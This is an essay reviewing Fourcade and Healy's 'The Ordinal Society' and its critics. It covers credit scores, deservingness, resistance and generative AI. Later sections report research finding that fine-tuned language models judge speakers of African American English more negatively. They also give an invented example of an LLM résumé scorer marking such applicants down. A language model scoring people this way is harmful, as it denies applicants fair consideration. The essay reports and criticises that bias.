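Fourcade and Healy argue that scores shape ideas about what people deserve. Because a score is based on recorded behavior, and behavior looks like a choice, a good score seems earned and a bad one seems to be the person's own fault. In *Tales of light and darkness*, they write that algorithms fed with behavioral data produce "moral intuitions about deservingness" that hide structural inequalities. For example, a borrower's file records a missed payment as conduct but leaves out the family's lack of savings. People may then try to teach the borrower better habits when the problem is a lack of money.

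The standard of good behavior is also commercial, because according to *The Ordinal Society*, each market defines it by what makes for a profitable sale (p. 248). In their 2017 article, Fourcade and Healy noted that sellers encourage subprime borrowers to feel that an expensive loan is right for them. So a product can feel like a good match because the seller has found a profitable customer.

In *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism*, Migozzi (2025) contrasts these borrowers with people who pay for premium memberships. Both pay extra, but premium members see the cost as a choice and a mark of distinction, and they accept ranked outcomes as a reflection of merit and self-worth. Few people would willingly accept the label "subprime." *Every Relevant Detail* describes social media users who suspect a platform of secretly hiding their posts when few people see them. Neither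 source measures how common these reactions are, but their interpretations and examples suggest that people find a ranking fairer when they do well in it.

In *Every Relevant Detail*, law professor Salomé Viljoen asks whether the problem with rationalized stratification is the rationalization or the stratification. Viljoen argues that not every hierarchy is unjust, since some people are more sought after in love than others and nobody has a right to be equally desired. Racial inequality, by contrast, was unjust long before anyone calculated it. *The Ordinal Society* could also be objecting to the loss of spontaneity when measured systems replace looser forms of social life.

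The answer affects what one would do about credit scores. If the harm is unequal access to money, a cap on interest rates might reduce it while leaving the scores in place. Lenders would have to collect less data, however, if the harm is constant measurement. Viljoen mainly objects that Fourcade and Healy imply a moral criticism without defending it or proposing a remedy. In *Tales of light and darkness*, they accept that they avoided a more normative position, choosing to examine how these systems produce moral judgments rather than recommend policy.

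### Where the argument may not apply

In her contribution to the symposium, Krippner describes insurance as a field where scoring has made limited progress. Insurers advertise personal prices based on how a customer brakes and takes corners, or on data from a fitness tracker, but they still set prices largely by groups such as gender, marital status and age. Krippner reports that they are interested in behavioral pricing but have not fully adopted it, and in many cases have not adopted it at all, because it is hard to combine with their existing categories.

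Fourcade and Healy reply that insurers have less incentive to change because the law lets them keep these categories, and that the industry is catching up fast. They also repeat their argument that a table of group prices and a set of individual scores are two forms of the same thing. Their point about the law is a concession that ordinalization depends on law and custom. Treating group prices and individual scores as the same thing makes insurance less of an exception, but if an old table of group prices already counts as scoring, it becomes harder to say what has spread.

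Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, asks in the same symposium where the ordinal society exists. Pardo-Guerra notes that people in Mexico and Brazil use Facebook more per capita than Americans do, and that credit scores matter there too. Yet neither country has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service that helps people track and manage their credit. People may therefore relate to their data differently even where the technology is similar. Pardo-Guerra also expects differences within countries, for instance between a porter at a Cambridge college and a young service worker in Manchester who uses Instagram to choose where to have brunch.

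Fourcade and Healy agree that these are open empirical questions. Their two main cases are the United States and China, and they expect targeted advertising to be less pervasive in poorer countries. There is some evidence that their ideas apply elsewhere. When Migozzi began fieldwork on housing in South Africa in 2015, conversations with township estate agents and bankers kept returning to credit scores. Bad scores shut people out of mortgages in a country where apartheid laws had long restricted who could own a home. This supports the argument about credit but does not show that ranking organizes the rest of South African life.

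Fourcade and Healy answer the charge that their account is too sweeping by citing a passage from the book (p. 260), where they argue that a way of organizing society can be pervasive without being "totalizing," or forcing every action into a single template. They think the useful questions are what counts as legitimate action in a given setting and who benefits. On this view, a bank manager may still make an exception for a customer, but has to justify departing from the score. This claim is more modest than the title suggests, and researchers could test it by recording how often officials overrule scores and what happens to officials who do.

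### Resistance

Several reviewers wanted more on how people might resist these systems. Michelle Jackson asked for remedies and set out a choice between reforming the systems and taking control of the data and algorithms behind them. Hatim Rahman, who studies how online platforms control workers, wanted more on how people could use the tools of ranking to regain power. In reply, Fourcade and Healy acknowledge that people often contest particular systems and sometimes get them abolished. But they argue that ranking is now so common that a unified challenge is hard to imagine (pp. 252–253). Ranking also encourages people to improve their own position, which weakens solidarity. And many people want services such as Uber, so a campaign to ban one has to oppose its own potential supporters.

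Chorev questions whether solidarity has weakened so much. The book argues that digital life divides people into ever narrower identities, but Black Lives Matter grew out of the experience of African Americans and welcomed people who did not share it. Chorev does not deny that identities can narrow, but thinks the book also needs to explain how such alliances form.

Fourcade and Healy's answer is more convincing for a general movement against scoring than for campaigns with a specific target. Civil rights groups, for example, got Facebook to stop offering "ethnic affinity" as an option for housing advertisements without having to challenge ranking as a whole.

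## What the book and its authors say about newer AI

Fourcade and Healy write in *The Ordinal Society* that personalization and "auto-generated content" have together "severely undermined the quality of search results" (p. 215, quoted in Chorev). Such content now includes the output of generative AI, models that produce new text or images. The phrase also fits older material, such as web pages that a program fills in from a template to attract clicks.

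The sentence is part of an argument about expertise in chapter 6. Search engines let people look up almost anything themselves, and Fourcade and Healy think this has become a habit, which they call "the searching disposition." People who once accepted an expert's answer now do their own research. But a personalized search engine favors pages it predicts the user will choose, so people tend to find support for what they already believe. Someone who suspects that a vaccine is dangerous will probably find pages that support the suspicion. Migozzi quotes the book as saying that knowledge then breaks up into "small islands" (p. 208). According to *Every Relevant Detail*, many people think pressure to place advertisements favorably has also made Google's results worse, a subject the book discusses on pages 24 and 144.

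Pardo-Guerra objected that expert authority was weakening before any of this. By the early 1990s, relations between American scientists and politicians had weakened. Federal research funding was stagnating, and in 1993 the government abandoned a giant particle accelerator. Chorev asked whether experts partly deserve their loss of authority, since technology companies now hold the best data and outside researchers depend on them for access. Fourcade and Healy said they had no simple answer, but agreed that only a few lucky or well-connected researchers get to see such data.

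The argument about search assumes that a user picks from a ranked list. A chatbot writes a single answer, which gives the company that trained it more influence over what the user reads. Chatbots could bring back a shared source of information, or make it easier to tell each user what they want to hear.

The book says little about generative AI. It came out in April 2024, less than a year and a half after ChatGPT. No chapter is mainly about generative AI, and Fourcade and Healy's online summary does not mention it. They write more about deep learning as a way to classify people. They argue that learning to predict accurately differs from learning how social processes really work (p. 97). They also say deep learning has "new and somewhat alien powers," because a classifier first translates the social world into data and may then rearrange its categories. A language model, which learns from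 huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, also takes its material from society, but it produces text that people read and send to each other. Fourcade and Healy discussed this later.

### Gifts, rituals and subscriptions

In a discussion with Carroll around the time the book came out, Healy said he expected language models to follow the path of earlier digital services. That path starts with the Maussian bargain, and what users give back now includes the questions they ask. Healy expected a few providers to dominate next, as Apple and Google do with smartphones. So far the market has stayed less concentrated than that, with several companies selling leading models and others letting anyone download theirs.

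Healy also saw a difference from earlier services. Developers had trained their models on the public web, and the models' output was now appearing there while people moved their conversations to newsletters and private chat groups. Healy said that if little remains in public except AI "slop," developers might have trouble finding good material to train future models, though he did not claim to know how this would turn out.

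Fourcade and the political scientist Henry Farrell published the essay *Large Language Models Will Upend Human Rituals* in *The Economist* on September 4, 2024. They argue that organizations depend on ceremonies such as reference letters, mandatory statements and annual performance reviews. Much of this writing is meant to show that everyone knows the rules, so clichés are enough. A language model can produce them quickly and adapt them to each case.

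In *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, Farrell (2024) describes a friend who spent hours writing a diversity statement for an employer and then had ChatGPT write another. The friend submitted the original but suspected that the employer would have preferred ChatGPT's bland one. Farrell explains this with an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who asked students where they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. They tended to choose Grand Central Station at midday because they expected others to find it obvious too. Farrell finds ChatGPT very good at producing such obvious answers, which is useful when a ritual's purpose is to get people to converge.

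Some rituals, however, also produce knowledge. A performance review should reflect what a manager has learned about an employee, and peer review should find errors in a paper. Fourcade and Farrell worry that people will use language models to perform the ceremony without the judgment behind it. An employee may accept a bad review from a manager who has worked hard on it, but not one the manager got from a chatbot. Farrell cites the business professor Ethan Mollick's report that 82.4 percent of scientists in one experiment found AI reviews of their papers more useful than at least some human ones. That is evidence about the quality of the comments, but it does not show that scientists would accept a rejection that no person had thought about.

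The essay is about ritual and does not use the book's theory of ranking, but both apply to performance reviews, which can decide who gets promoted or fired. If a language model writes the review, the employee is in a classification situation whose criteria the manager may not know either.

Fourcade and Healy returned to language models briefly in 2025. In their reply to Chorev, Krippner and Pardo-Guerra, they wrote that public provision of services such as search and language models seems "simply inconceivable today," at least among American policymakers, although publicly funded institutions helped invent the underlying infrastructure. In *Tales of light and darkness* (July 2025), they included chatbots among the platforms with increasingly steep subscription schedules, which give more capable services to people who pay more. They saw this as one of several ways ranking systems concentrate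 power, along with rich owners buying media outlets and lobbying governments. They added that the future looked darker than when the book came out.

Neither Fourcade nor Healy takes a position on catastrophic risk from AI in the essay, the interview or the two replies.

### Large models as social technologies

In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give a more general account of AI. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and a large model does something similar for the text and images that people have put online.

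All such summaries leave things out. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which before 2008 tracked a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. They expect large models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform. But they also think people could design systems in which models with different perspectives debate each other.

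Neither Fourcade nor Healy wrote this article, but Fourcade had made a related comparison in an earlier article with Farrell, *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. Farrell describes that earlier article as a comparison of machine learning with the bureaucracies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

When *The Ordinal Society* appeared, Farrell valued it for addressing a different question, how ranking technologies shape people's view of themselves and each other. A job application shows how the two accounts differ. Farrell and colleagues point out that someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters the model learned from. Fourcade and Healy's framework applies later, when an employer scores the letter and the applicant has to live with the result. Farrell and colleagues also discuss remedies more in the *Science*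 article. Their examples include libel law and editors for print, and deposit insurance for banking, all of which took sustained effort to establish.

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them bigger will not change this. That part of the article is out of date, because companies now use language models as agents that complete long software tasks on their own. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) still describes language models as statistical models of language that people can rig up to "loosely approximate human reasoning," which understates what the models can do. The comparison with markets and bureaucracies does not depend on this point, because a model can act on a user's behalf and still be a summary of what other people have written.

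### Fine-tuning and inequality

Before a company releases a language model, it usually fine-tunes it, which means training it further to give the kind of answers the company wants. A common method starts with workers who compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model then learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a worker preferring answer A to answer B is

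P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a worker will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The company then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. TrueSkill turns game results into ratings in a similar way. By the book's definitions, scoring the model's answers is ordinal judgment, although it doesn't rank people.

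The sociologist Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, studied documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to see how this process affects social hierarchies. Zajko argues that companies fine-tune their models mainly to protect their business. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist and sexist messages, and later developers wanted to avoid such scandals. OpenAI gave workers 16 pages of labeling instructions for one early model, but research Zajko cites found that workers in this industry often have to guess what the client wants, and that in practice a label counts as "accurate" if their superiors agree with it.

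Zajko accepts that fine-tuning has had real effects. The leading chatbots affirm equality between men and women and refuse openly sexist requests. But the changes can be shallow or temporary. In 2023 OpenAI published pictures of veterinarians that its image generator DALL-E 3 had made before and after tuning, and the later ones showed more racial diversity. When Zajko ran the same request 40 times in August 2024, the veterinarians were as uniformly white as in the pictures from before the tuning. Zajko calls this kind of test a "poke" rather than an audit, and OpenAI may have changed the system several times.

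Zajko also discusses stronger evidence from a 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. Models fine-tuned with human feedback avoided openly racist judgments when African Americans were named as a group. But when given text written in African American English, the models still produced more negative judgments of its speakers, including about their character, criminality and suitable occupations. This resembles the book's argument about credit, in which lenders' formulas no longer include race but its effects remain in the payment records.

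### When a language model ranks people

An employer can give a general-purpose language model a job description and a stack of résumés and ask it to score each applicant. Unlike a credit model, which learns from old loans whose outcomes the lender knows, the language model doesn't need records of past employees, because the employer can describe a good candidate in a sentence. This lets even small firms that could never have built a classifier rank applicants cheaply.

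Suppose an employer uses a language model to score two equally qualified applicants on a résumé and a short statement, and one applicant's statement contains features of African American English. If the pattern that Hofmann and colleagues found carries over to hiring, the model may give that applicant a lower score, such as 78 instead of 82 (the numbers are invented). An employer that interviews everyone above 80 would then reject that applicant and interview the other. The employer could check for this by submitting the same statement in both dialects and comparing the scores.

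This case fits the book's account of how new scores reproduce old inequalities. Zajko also mentions that chatbots still produce gendered résumés. An applicant who asks a chatbot for help may therefore send the employer a stereotyped résumé, which a second model then scores.

How much a low score matters also depends on which applications the recruiter reads. A recruiter who reads all of them can notice that the applicant who scored 78 is as well qualified as the one who scored 82. If the recruiter opens only the applications above the cutoff, they will treat the low score as fact because they never see any evidence that it was wrong.

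Chorev asks who would want a single ranking of everyone. Language models could produce one without anyone wanting it, if thousands of employers use the same few models. If one model gives low scores to a certain way of writing, an applicant who writes that way could get low scores from every employer that uses it, even though each employer asked for its own ranking. How often this happens depends on how much employers' instructions change the scores.

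The framework is harder to apply to generated text. Healy told Carroll that organizations trust behavioral data because it seems more truthful than what people say about themselves, as when a watch counts steps more reliably than its owner does. A cover letter written by a chatbot reveals little about the applicant, and an employer who knows this may give up on letters and look for records that are harder to fake. In that case, generative AI would increase the demand for measurement.

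An agent that acts for its user needs access to the person's messages, accounts and calendar, so it extends the exchange of data for services that the book describes. But the records it leaves no longer show only what the person did. Suppose the borrower from the earlier example pays for an agent that moves money between accounts so that no bill is late. The borrower's credit score rises, and lenders take this as a sign of reliability, when it may only show that the borrower could afford the agent. Fourcade and Healy's remarks on tiered subscriptions address unequal access to agents, but their explanation of why scores seem deserved does not yet account for agents, because it assumes that people see recorded behavior as a person's own choice.
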